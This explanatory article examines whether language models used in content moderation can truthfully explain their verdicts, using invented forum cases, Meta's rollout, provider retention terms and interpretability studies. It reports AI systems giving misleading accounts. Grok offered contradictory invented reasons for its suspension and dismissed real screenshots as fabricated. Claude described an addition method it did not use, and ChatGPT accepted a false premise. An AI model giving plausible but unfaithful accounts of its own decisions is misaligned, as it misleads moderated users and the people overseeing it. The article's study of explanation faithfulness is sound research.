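# Can foundation models explain content moderation decisions?

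## What counts as explaining a moderation decision?

Content moderation means deciding whether posts and accounts on an online service break its rules, and what to do about the ones that do. The service might delete a post, show it to fewer people or suspend the account behind it. Large services receive far more posts than their staff could read, so they have long left part of this work to software. A growing part of that software consists of large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it. When asked why it flagged a post, an LLM will answer in clear, confident sentences, which older moderation software could not do. It is much harder to find out whether that answer describes how the LLM reached its decision.

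An LLM of this sort is usually a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt to many uses. The provider is the company that trains and supplies the model, and the platform is the service that uses it to moderate its own users. One company can be both. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of a Financial Times report, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own new model, Muse Spark. Google was the provider when Meta used Gemini, but Meta is both provider and platform when it uses Muse Spark.

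A moderation decision usually involves more than a model's answer. A post passes through a moderation pipeline, the full sequence of filters, models, rules and people that determines what happens to it. A model in that pipeline returns a verdict, which is a label such as "violates Rule 4". The outcome is what then happens to the post or the account, and it is all that most users see.

### From fingerprints to written policies

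The earliest automated moderation tools were easy to explain because they did little. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a short history for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, begins with spam filters, lists of banned words and hash matching. Hash matching catches material that someone has already identified. The software computes a short fingerprint from each uploaded file and compares it with a stored list of fingerprints, such as those of child sexual abuse images or terrorist videos. When a file matches, "this file is on the list" is nearly the complete explanation, and anyone with access to the list can confirm it.

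In 2017, Facebook described its use of AI to find violent extremist content as "fairly recent". A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content the company removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. In 2020, the pandemic left platforms with fewer human moderators while people spent more time on social media, and platforms relied much more on automation. The EFF asked at the time for the new measures to be temporary, but they stayed in place.

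The standard tool in those years was the trained classifier, a model that returns a label or a score for a post, usually without giving reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers gather thousands of examples, label each as safe or unsafe under a policy, and train the classifier on the labels. Because the policy itself is not part of the training data, the classifier learns whatever the unsafe examples have in common, which may not be what the policy's writers had in mind. The platform then sets a threshold, the score above which it acts. If it removes a post that scored 0.93 against a threshold of 0.90, those two numbers accurately describe what happened, but the user learns almost nothing from them.

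In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. Each takes a written policy, called a policy prompt, and the content to judge, and returns a conclusion along with its reasoning. A video game forum, for example, could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating. When the rules change, moderators edit the prompt, whereas a classifier would need retraining. The model writes its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its conclusion, and OpenAI tells developers that they can review it "to understand how the model is reaching its decisions". That is a strong claim, because it assumes that the written reasoning is a record of what the model did.

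OpenAI acknowledges that the approach has drawbacks. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still judge content more accurately, and reasoning through a policy for every post takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to do across a whole platform. In its own products, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers, which are not given the written policy, to choose which content its internal reasoning model will examine.

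An LLM doesn't have to learn moderation from a rulebook. Meta's models train on the past decisions of human reviewers, according to The Decoder. A model trained this way may cite a rule fluently even when it is following the reviewers' habits, including their mistakes.

### Meta's plan of March 2026

In May 2025, Meta wrote that it was beginning to see LLMs "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas" (quoted in Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, 2025). Meta was also using LLMs to clear posts it was highly confident broke no rule, which left its reviewers more time for the doubtful ones.

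The larger step came the following March, when Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement across its apps and rely less on outside contractors. Each system would take over only after it had consistently done better than the existing methods. The enforcement system is LLM-based, according to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), although Meta's announcement does not contain the words "language model". The Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, has had early and confidential access to the system.

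Meta published early results with the plan. The new systems found and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They caught twice as much prohibited adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%, and in a broader test one system cut views of ads containing scams and other serious violations by 7%. The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered around 80 languages.

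In one of Meta's examples, a system prevented an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each change looks harmless by itself to a person reviewing the account. An honest explanation of the decision would have to cite all three changes together, because none was enough alone.

In later tests, which The Decoder also covers, Meta's language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. By then LLMs had taken over roughly half of the review requests that used to go to people, and Meta planned to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. One insider objected that the models still removed or quietly hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence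 of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a companion page to the announcement, says staff still write the policies, train and test the systems, and make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Users can still appeal against action on their posts, but the page does not list the first decision to remove an ordinary post among the tasks reserved for people.

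Meta puts its enforcement precision for the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision ordinarily means the share of actions that were correct, so about one in eleven actions on Facebook was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that less than 0.1% of content was removed incorrectly in late 2025. This figure is much lower because it is a share of everything people posted, which came to hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, while precision covers only the items Meta acted on. Precision is therefore more relevant to someone whose post was removed.

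These numbers concern whether Meta reached the right outcome. They don't show whether it can truthfully tell a user how it got there, and so far there is mostly hope that it can. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs of the Oversight Board, lists better explanations to users among the possible benefits of Meta's plan. It also urges Meta to publish its test results and warns of bias, hallucination (when a model confidently makes things up) and trouble with sarcasm and coded language. ECNL, a European civil liberties organisation, reports in *Algorithmic gatekeepers* that platforms already use LLMs to notify users as well as to remove content. Meta has also added an AI support assistant to its apps that can help people see why their content was removed.

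### What a user may be asking

"Why was this removed?" is ambiguous. The user may want to know the cause, which is whatever produced the outcome. They may want the justification, which is the rule that warrants the outcome and the argument that the post falls under it. Or they may want recourse, which is something they can change that would alter the outcome.

An invented example shows how these differ. A cooking forum bans personal attacks and enforces the rule with a classifier. In the classifier's training examples, personal attacks tended to be in capitals, and it learned to rely almost entirely on that feature. A member posts "YOUR RECIPE RUINED MY SUNDAY" and the forum takes it down.

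The cause is the capital letters, which pushed the score over the threshold. The forum could cite its rule on personal attacks as the justification, but this would be weak, since a complaint about a recipe is hardly an attack on a person. The recourse is to repost the comment without all caps. If the member had written "YOU ARE A FILTHY LIAR", the cause would be the same, but the justification would be sound. If the member then tried to follow the rule by posting "THANK YOU FOR THE LOVELY RECIPE", the forum would remove that comment too. Advice based on the justification fails here because the classifier was never applying the rule. Good advice on what to change depends on knowing the cause.

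Meta reports that a software bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. If the bug caused Meta to remove a post wrongly, no rule warranted the removal, and rewording the post might not have prevented it.

Much of the trouble comes from the word "because". "We removed your post because it attacked another member" could describe what caused the removal or what justifies it. The platform may mean only that the rule covers the post, but the user will naturally read the notice as an account of what happened. The justification may be enough for someone drafting an appeal, since the appeal will depend on whether the rule applies, and the law has its own requirements for what a platform must disclose. The justification would not help an engineer find the fault in the cooking forum's classifier.

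### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems use two terms, plausibility and faithfulness, to describe what goes wrong in such a notice. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) take both terms from earlier authors and insist on distinguishing them. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately the interpretation reflects the process by which the model reached its decision.

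On the cooking forum, "your post attacked another member" is a plausible explanation because it sounds like a reason a moderator would have, but it is unfaithful because the classifier reacted to the capitals. The faithful explanation, "your post was in capitals", is implausible. Hardly anyone would believe that a forum enforces a rule on personal attacks that way, and the member would probably take the message for a glitch or a brush-off. It is still the more valuable explanation because it shows that the classifier is reacting to the wrong feature.

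Jacovi and Goldberg describe a case closer to the way language models work. Engineers attach a text generator to a model and train the generator on human-written explanations. It learns what a good explanation sounds like, but its training doesn't guarantee any connection between its explanations and how the model decided. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation beside it and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. The stakes are usually lower in moderation, but a convincing reason for a mistaken removal can similarly mislead a user into giving up a good appeal.

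The definitions imply that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. When users rate a notice as clear and reasonable, they are rating its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation loses something by simplifying, and they call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task.

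Their definition concerns a single model and its prediction, but a moderated user wants to know about an outcome that the whole pipeline produces. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model's prediction and still leave out why the user's account was removed.

### The Northside post

Consider, finally, a local forum, also invented. Its Rule 4 forbids comparing people to animals, and its Rule 7 forbids publishing private phone numbers. One evening a user posts this:

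> Keep the Northside lot out of the meeting. They breed like rats. Ring their ringleader on 555-0142.

A forum removes a user's post and suspends their account after a series of steps, only one of which was a language model's verdict. The user asks why.

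## Why might the model's provider not know how a decision was reached?

The forum chose every part of the pipeline that handled the Northside post, set the numbers that connect them, and keeps most of the records. Unless the forum shares those records, the company that built the model has no way to learn what happened to the post.

### From post to suspension

Six steps could have affected the outcome:

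| Step | What happened | Who controls it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | No file to compare | The forum and whoever compiles the list | The forum |
| First filter | Score of 0.71 against a threshold of 0.60 | The forum | The forum |
| Language model | "Violates Rule 4" | The provider trains the model; the forum writes the policy prompt | The forum, and perhaps the provider for a time |
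| Rules engine | Removed the post, counted a third violation in 90 days, suspended the account | The forum | The forum |
| Human review | None before the suspension | The forum | The forum |
| Appeal | Open to the user | The forum | The forum |

Hash matching did not affect the decision because the post was plain text. If the user had attached an image from the list, the forum would have removed it immediately, and the language model would not have affected the outcome.

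The first filter is a classifier small enough to run on every post. Its score of 0.71 meant only that the post was suspicious enough to send to the language model, not that it broke a rule. If the threshold had been 0.75, the forum would have left the post up without sending it to the language model.

OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which messages reach its internal reasoning model, Safety Reasoner. For biology and self-harm, these classifiers have high recall, so they catch nearly everything relevant but also raise many false alarms. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches. The filters also limit what the reasoning model's records can explain, because Safety Reasoner produces no verdict or reasoning for a harmful message that a filter misses.

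A platform can greatly change which posts it removes by moving a threshold, without changing the model. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) records a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference. Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now said that Meta had lowered its confidence threshold for Arabic content from 85% to 25% during a crisis. A post that the classifier scored at 50% would have stayed up before the change and come down after it. The score would be the same, so the explanation for the removal is the decision by Meta's staff to lower the threshold.

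The language model receives the forum's policy prompt, the post, and any context the forum chooses to add, such as earlier messages in the thread. If the thread belonged to a role-playing game in which "the Northside lot" were a rival gang, the model might find no violation, but only if the forum included enough of the thread to show this.

The forum also decides what sort of answer it wants. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) shows developers how to ask for a bare 0 or 1, the rule the post breaks, or the rule and a short rationale. It also advises them to specify which rule takes priority when a post breaks several. The Northside post contains a phone number, which Rule 7 forbids, yet the verdict mentions only Rule 4. Perhaps the model overlooked the number, or perhaps the forum had asked for only the most serious violation. Someone would have to read the policy prompt to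 find out.

### The strike count

The verdict then goes to a rules engine, software that combines signals from different sources and acts on them. One example is Osprey, which the chat service Discord built and released through ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open-source safety tools. Miller and Ayu explain how it works in *Osprey*, a post on Discord's engineering blog. The platform sends Osprey a description of each event, such as a login or a new message, and Osprey checks it against rules that staff write in a simple language based on Python. A rule can call a model and treat the score as one condition among several. When the conditions hold, Osprey can reject the event, attach a label such as "spammer" to the account, or both.

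In December 2025, Discord was using Osprey with 2,288 rules to handle about 400 million events a day, and the average event triggered around 500 of those rules. At Bluesky, a social network, the first set of automated rules led to more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day, according to ROOST. Many such actions don't need a language model. OpenAI's guide recommends that Osprey call gpt-oss-safeguard only in ambiguous cases.

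Rules can also take a user's history into account. Blacksky's *Osprey Rules*, a copy of the software's documentation, shows labels that expire after seven days, so an event on Monday can affect how Osprey treats the same account on Thursday. Discord keeps counts in a separate Counter service, which it left out of the public release because the service depends heavily on Discord's internal databases. The documentation also says that Osprey normally skips any rule that relies on missing data. Two identical posts could therefore have different outcomes if a call to a model failed for one of them.

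The forum suspends an account at its third violation in 90 days. Similarly, YouTube may permanently remove a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. Suppose the Northside user already had two violations, one 80 days old and one 12 days old. The new verdict brought the count to three, so the rules engine suspended the account.

If someone with a clean record had posted the same words, the filter would have given the same score and the model the same verdict. The forum would have removed the post but left the account open with one violation. The forum never included the violation count in the model's input, so the model's answer could not explain why the two users were treated differently. If the Northside user had waited eleven days to post, the oldest violation would have expired and the account would have stayed open.

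"Your post compared people to rats" is therefore a reasonable explanation of the removal, but it explains the suspension poorly because it covers only one of the three violations. If the user thinks the forum was wrong about an earlier violation, that is probably the most useful point to raise in an appeal, and the language model's answer about the new post would not include it.

### Review and appeal

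Many companies have people check only some of a model's answers, often those with the lowest confidence. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), Box, which stores and manages business documents, uses OpenAI's hosted Decisions API to automate routine cases and send lower-confidence ones to reviewers. For moderation, ROOST says its tool Coop sorts cases into queues for human reviewers and can run on a platform's own servers.

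No one at the forum looked at the Northside post before the suspension. If the user appeals, a moderator will read it and might decide that "breed like rats" was a crude insult of the kind the forum usually tolerates, but keep the post down under Rule 7 because it contains a private phone number. The explanation in the model's verdict would then no longer be the forum's reason for keeping the post down.

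### What the provider can see

How much the provider sees depends on where the model runs. It sees least when it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, and lets platforms run the model themselves, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss-safeguard. If a forum runs that model on its own server, OpenAI receives neither the posts nor the model's verdicts.

The forum can still have good records of the decision. When Osprey calls gpt-oss-safeguard, it logs which rule called the model, which policy category the model returned and what rationale it gave. Those logs stay with the platform because organisations run Osprey on their own infrastructure. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* lists full control of data among the software's advantages. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that OpenAI could not explain the suspension.

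With a hosted service, the forum sends the prompt and the post to the provider's servers and receives an answer. The provider has to process the post but might not keep it for long. Two large providers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had the following terms in November 2026.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for monitoring abuse for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect people from harm. OpenAI keeps no such logs for its moderation endpoint, a separate service for classifying content. With OpenAI's approval, customers can have their content left out of the logs, an arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI still keeps images for manual review if they appear to show child sexual abuse.

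Anthropic normally deletes business customers' API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. It also offers zero data retention on request, but *API and data retention* excludes several of its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly authorises it. Those models require 30 days of retention. If a platform uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, the retained data stays in the platform's Amazon environment, so Anthropic may have nothing to look up.

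These periods are short compared with the forum's 90-day window. The Northside user's oldest violation, which first put the account at risk, was 80 days old at the time of the suspension. Under a 30-day limit, the provider would have deleted its copy of that case 50 days before the suspension, though it might still have the post that triggered the suspension.

Anthropic keeps some material much longer. If its safety classifiers flag a conversation as breaking its usage policy, it may hold the inputs and outputs for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the classifier results. A forum that uses Claude for moderation regularly sends it abusive posts, so some might well set off these classifiers. But the scores measure whether someone is misusing Claude, so the Northside user could not learn from them whether the post broke Rule 4, let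 alone why the account was suspended.

Even if a provider kept a perfect copy of every request, it would not see most of the moderation process. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes a service for questions with a limited range of answers. A forum could ask it how likely it is that a post compares people to animals, receive the answer 0.83 and apply its own threshold. OpenAI would have the question and the probability for a while, but not the threshold, the user's strike count or the outcome, unless the forum had included them in the request. OpenAI similarly tells developers who use gpt-oss-safeguard that they decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions.

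A company that is both provider and platform is in the best position to know how a decision was reached. When Meta moderates Instagram with Muse Spark, it can in principle bring together the training data, the policy prompt, the scores, the account's history and the reviewer's notes. When it used Gemini, Google could have seen at most the part of this that Meta sent. But even when one company has all the records, the person who answers an appeal may not be able to read them. Discord's staff, for example, need a proper justification to open certain events or accounts in Osprey, because the data is sensitive. A support worker might therefore have to send the user a standard notice even though an engineer at the same company could find the real cause in minutes.

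### What full logs leave out

If the forum and the provider pooled everything they have, they could explain most of the suspension, including the strike count that turned a removal into something more serious. They would have much more trouble explaining the model's verdict. Better record-keeping would solve the provider's other problems, but logs show only what went into the model and what came out, not why that input led to that output. ECNL warns that even the developers of an LLM and the platforms that deploy it may not understand why it made a particular content decision.

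Another company may also have changed the model after the provider supplied it. According to ECNL, companies that don't develop their own LLMs typically fine-tune someone else's (train it further on their own examples), write prompts for it, or both. Some smaller startups fine-tune models for moderation and sell them to platforms. If a startup had trained the forum's model on decisions from a very strict children's site, the model might now treat almost any rude comparison as a violation. The provider's tests would not reveal this, because it ran them before the startup changed the model. The startup might not know either, unless it had checked.

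Hosted models also change. OpenAI's documentation lists some models with a date, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and others only by a general name, such as gpt-6-luna. If the forum logged only a general name and the provider has since updated the model behind it, a later test will examine a different model from the one that judged the post. The forum's rules may also have changed. Discord can start using new Osprey rules without deploying new software, and Osprey's documentation warns that renaming a rule may affect searches of past results.

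A decision can also depend on chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can judge the same post differently on different runs. If engineers submitted the Northside post 100 times, they might get "violates Rule 4" 83 times and "no violation" 17 times. An accurate explanation would then have to include that the post was a close call for this model and that the user was slightly unlucky, because on any of those 17 runs the post would have stayed up and the account would have stayed open.

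### What the provider does know

Providers do know things about a model that no platform could learn from its own logs, such as how they trained it. OpenAI, for instance, rewarded Safety Reasoner for matching the correct judgments of human experts. If those experts had tended to judge animal comparisons harshly, OpenAI could find that pattern in the training data, whereas a platform would see only strict verdicts.

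Test results can be just as informative. OpenAI's guide reports that gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of around 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but that early testing suggests 400 to 600 works best. Applying several policies at once causes "small but meaningful" losses in accuracy. If the forum had pasted all its rules, with a long history of amendments, into a single prompt, OpenAI could suggest without seeing the post that the prompt's length had contributed to a mistaken verdict.

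A provider with a logged case can also rerun it, changing one thing at a time. It could delete only "They breed like rats" from the Northside post. If the model then stopped flagging violations of Rule 4, that sentence was probably decisive. Otherwise, the model was responding to something else, perhaps the phone number or the hostile tone. The test requires the same model version, the full prompt, the original settings, and enough runs to allow for chance. A platform can run it too, but only the provider of a hosted model can inspect the model's internal workings.

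The provider's choices also affect more than one platform, which is central to the argument about concentration that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) made in 2025. A handful of companies build the leading models, and most platforms adapt one of these instead of building their own. A choice made in training can therefore affect what people may say on many services at once, which ECNL calls "algorithmic monoculture". Its main example is Palestine-related content, which moderation systems have disproportionately labelled as terrorist. ECNL argues that if a foundation model learns this bias, every platform that uses the model will inherit it unless the platform corrects it through fine-tuning. ECNL's representative made the same argument at the Internet Governance Forum that June.

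The mechanism is plausible, but ECNL has better evidence for the bias than for its spread. The sources it cites for the Palestinian example concern the Oversight Board's opinion on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". That opinion was about Meta's own policy, so it doesn't show a bias passing from one foundation model to several platforms. Written policies could also make platforms less alike, since two forums can give the same model opposite rules on insults, and it may follow each forum's rules. The shared training is likely to matter most where the rules are vague, for example where they don't define what counts as comparing people to animals and the model has to interpret the phrase.

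ECNL notes that there is hardly any public information about who uses LLMs for moderation, so it is hard to measure how far this has gone. It recommends that platforms use more than one LLM, ask providers about training data and known biases, and negotiate the right to audit them. Audits would help with explanations. If a model misreads a phrase on fifty forums, each forum sees only a few odd decisions, but the provider could recognise the same fault behind them all.

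Providers publish little that would help outsiders see such patterns. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores the developers of foundation models on how open they are. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the use and impact of models after release were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, because the researchers raised the standard for several of the 100 indicators, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). They also scored some of the 13 companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time.

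A company with a low disclosure score may still know a good deal about how customers use its models, but keep that information to itself or share it selectively. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on non-public disclosures. Information shared this way is unlikely to reach a small forum trying to work out why its model keeps misreading an insult.

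## What can a model say when it is asked afterwards?

When the records don't explain a decision, the obvious shortcut is to ask a model. The Northside user could ask a general chatbot that had no part in the suspension. The forum's staff could ask the model that gave the verdict, either in a new session a week later or right after the verdict in the same conversation. All three might give the same reply, "The post compared people to rats, which Rule 4 forbids." How much to trust that reply depends on what information the model had when it answered.

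### When another system made the decision

On 11 August 2025, the social network X suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into it. Users said the account was back in under thirty minutes, and people began asking Grok what had happened.

Gizmodo (2025) collected three incompatible replies from Grok about whether and why it had been suspended from X. One confirmed a suspension for "inappropriate posts" and added that xAI had since removed them. Another, which Gizmodo had only from users' screenshots, attributed the suspension to Grok's statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. The third, sent to a different user, read: "No, it's not true. I'm fully operational and unsuspended on X."

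Al-Sibai, in *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*, found other replies attributing the suspension to mass reporting by users, a glitch, and "earlier incidents in July", probably a reference to when Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Shown screenshots of its suspended account, Grok suggested they were fabricated. It also argued that if its account were suspended, "I couldn't reply to you!" This is sound reasoning about whether the account was suspended at the time of the reply, but the users were asking about a suspension that had already ended.

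Grok told an AFP reporter that an update in July had loosened its filters, which led it to write bluntly about Gaza and set off flags for hate speech. It also accused Musk and xAI of censoring it. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". According to AFP's report, carried by Prothom Alo as *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, there was no official explanation. Gizmodo reports that X attributed the suspension to "inappropriate posts", but the only statement it quotes with those words is Grok's, so it may have presented the chatbot's guess as the company's reason.

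Musk had an interest in playing the episode down, and "a dumb error" is too vague to explain it. But his remark about Grok fits the way chatbots work. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word based on the preceding text. That text contains the company's instructions, the user's question and any search results, and the rest of the model's information comes from training. If none of this includes a record of the suspension, the model still produces an answer, most likely the sort of reason people usually give. PC Gamer's *AI chatbot once again transforms from super genius into stupid tool* describes Grok's replies this way.

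This would also explain the contradictions. "Why did X suspend you?" presupposes the suspension, while "Is it true that X suspended you?" leaves room for a denial. Chance also affects the choice of words. Searching doesn't necessarily help, because a search of X in the hours after the suspension would have turned up mostly other people's guesses. One of Grok's explanations may have been correct, but readers had no way to tell which.

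A chatbot with access to the right record is much better placed to explain a moderation decision. Meta's AI support assistant, like Grok in this episode, has to explain decisions that other systems made. Meta previewed it in December 2025, in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, and began a worldwide rollout in March 2026. Meta says the assistant should help people see why their content was taken down, how to appeal and what happens next.

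It is less clear what information the assistant looks up. On its *Customer support* page, Meta promises help "tailored to your account, device, and recent activity". Recent activity might include a removed post and the rule Meta cited. The March announcement doesn't say whether the assistant can also see the score, the threshold, the account's earlier violations or a reviewer's notes. Meta reports that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience, but good ratings aren't evidence that the assistant's explanations are faithful. Accurate answers matter most to people who can't get help elsewhere, such as the Toronto woman in Karadeglija (2026), *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*, who says she could reach only AI chatbots after Meta shut down her accounts.

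If the Northside forum had a similar assistant that could read the rules engine's log, the assistant could tell the user that this was the third violation in 90 days and give the dates of the other two. That would explain the suspension better than the verdict does. The assistant could still add a reason that isn't in the log. The forum could limit the harm by showing the user the log entry next to the assistant's answer.

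### When the model decided in an earlier session

Unlike Grok, the forum's own model gave the verdict, but in a new session it has no memory of the case. Using a language model doesn't change its weights, and its internal computations don't carry over from one session to the next. Some chatbots appear to remember earlier conversations because their software saves text from them and adds it to the new one.

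A model may go along with a question even when its premise is false. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes ChatGPT going along with a made-up conversation from "last month" in which it had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. The post criticizes people, including journalists, for asking chatbots why they did something and then treating the reply "as if it means anything".

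If a moderator pastes the Northside post and the old verdict into a new session and asks for the reason, the model reads the post again and writes an argument for the verdict. The argument can be useful as a justification, since the moderator can compare it with Rule 4. But it comes from a second reading, and the model might have reached a different verdict if the moderator had left the old one out.

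If nobody has updated the model, the new session uses the same weights as the old one, so the model's habits of judgment are the same too. A model might therefore be able to describe how it generally decides even though it can't remember a particular decision. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers made up 100 shoppers, each choosing between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos, and each shopper had a random weight between −100 and +100 for every attribute. The shopper multiplied each attribute's value by its weight, added the results and took the option with the higher total. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was −80, he would lean towards low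 ceilings.

The researchers trained each model on 50 choices per shopper, 5,000 in all, without showing it the shoppers' random weights. They then calculated the weights each model was using from a fresh set of its choices. These closely matched the random weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. In separate sessions, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without showing it any of its choices.

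The table shows how well the reported weights matched the weights the models used:

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the weights of the trained one | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New shoppers, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
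| New shoppers, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models scored near zero, which confirms that common sense was no help with random weights. The trained models were describing something they had learned about their own choices. For the new shoppers, the models relied on preferences they already had. Practice in reporting helped there too, so it had taught them more than a list of answers.

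The reports were still rough. A correlation of 0.54 means they accounted for about 29% of the variation in the real weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may just have made them more likely to state the matching weights.

This suggests that the forum could reasonably ask its model how much weight it usually gives animal comparisons. The answer might be informative, particularly after training, but it would describe only a general tendency. A model that normally gives animal comparisons a lot of weight could still have flagged the Northside post mainly for its hostile tone.

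Other studies of this kind of self-knowledge disagree. In 2024, Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by working out its answer and then describing it, which shows what the model would do but not why. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts that result with a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

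### When the question comes in the same conversation

A model has the best chance of explaining its decision accurately when the moderator asks for the reason directly below the verdict. A model splits text into tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A mechanism called attention lets the computation for a new token draw on the activations of earlier ones, so an explanation written below the verdict can draw on activations from the verdict and the text before it.

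So when the moderator types "Why?", the model can still access the activations it computed while reading "They breed like rats" and just before giving its verdict. If the provider's servers have discarded them, the same model can recompute them from the same text.

A model can read the internal states it stored while making a decision, but it won't necessarily use them to explain that decision. The text of the post, the policy prompt and the verdict is enough to compose a convincing explanation, and a different model shown the same conversation might write the same one. The stored states are also hard to use because each layer can read only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens. If information formed in the late layers, few layers remain to turn it into words.

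Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The researchers had traced the model's internal steps and found a different method. One path estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92. Another worked out the last digit from a kind of memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. The researchers repeated the tracing on the conversation in which they asked for the explanation and found the same paths.

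Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it learns to add separately, as training adjusts its weights to produce correct answers. Nothing in this process makes the model's explanation match the method it uses. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) makes the same point for general readers.

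The model's explanation gives a correct way to get 95, but it justifies the answer without describing what caused it. A moderation model has likewise read many human explanations of why posts break rules, so it could write a good one for a verdict it reached some other way. This gap is harmless in arithmetic, where there is only one right answer, but a good argument for removing a post may hide the fact that the model was reacting to capital letters.

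### Planting a thought

One example can't show that models never report on their own states. To find out whether they sometimes do, a researcher needs to know what state the model is in when it answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by putting a known state into the model.

He first set out four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. A chatbot that calls itself a language model is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. The third condition is that the model can't get the information by rereading its own output. Finally, it must register the state before putting it into words, so saying a word that happens to be active isn't enough. An explanation that a moderation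 model pieces together from its own written verdict would fail the third condition, however sensible it sounded.

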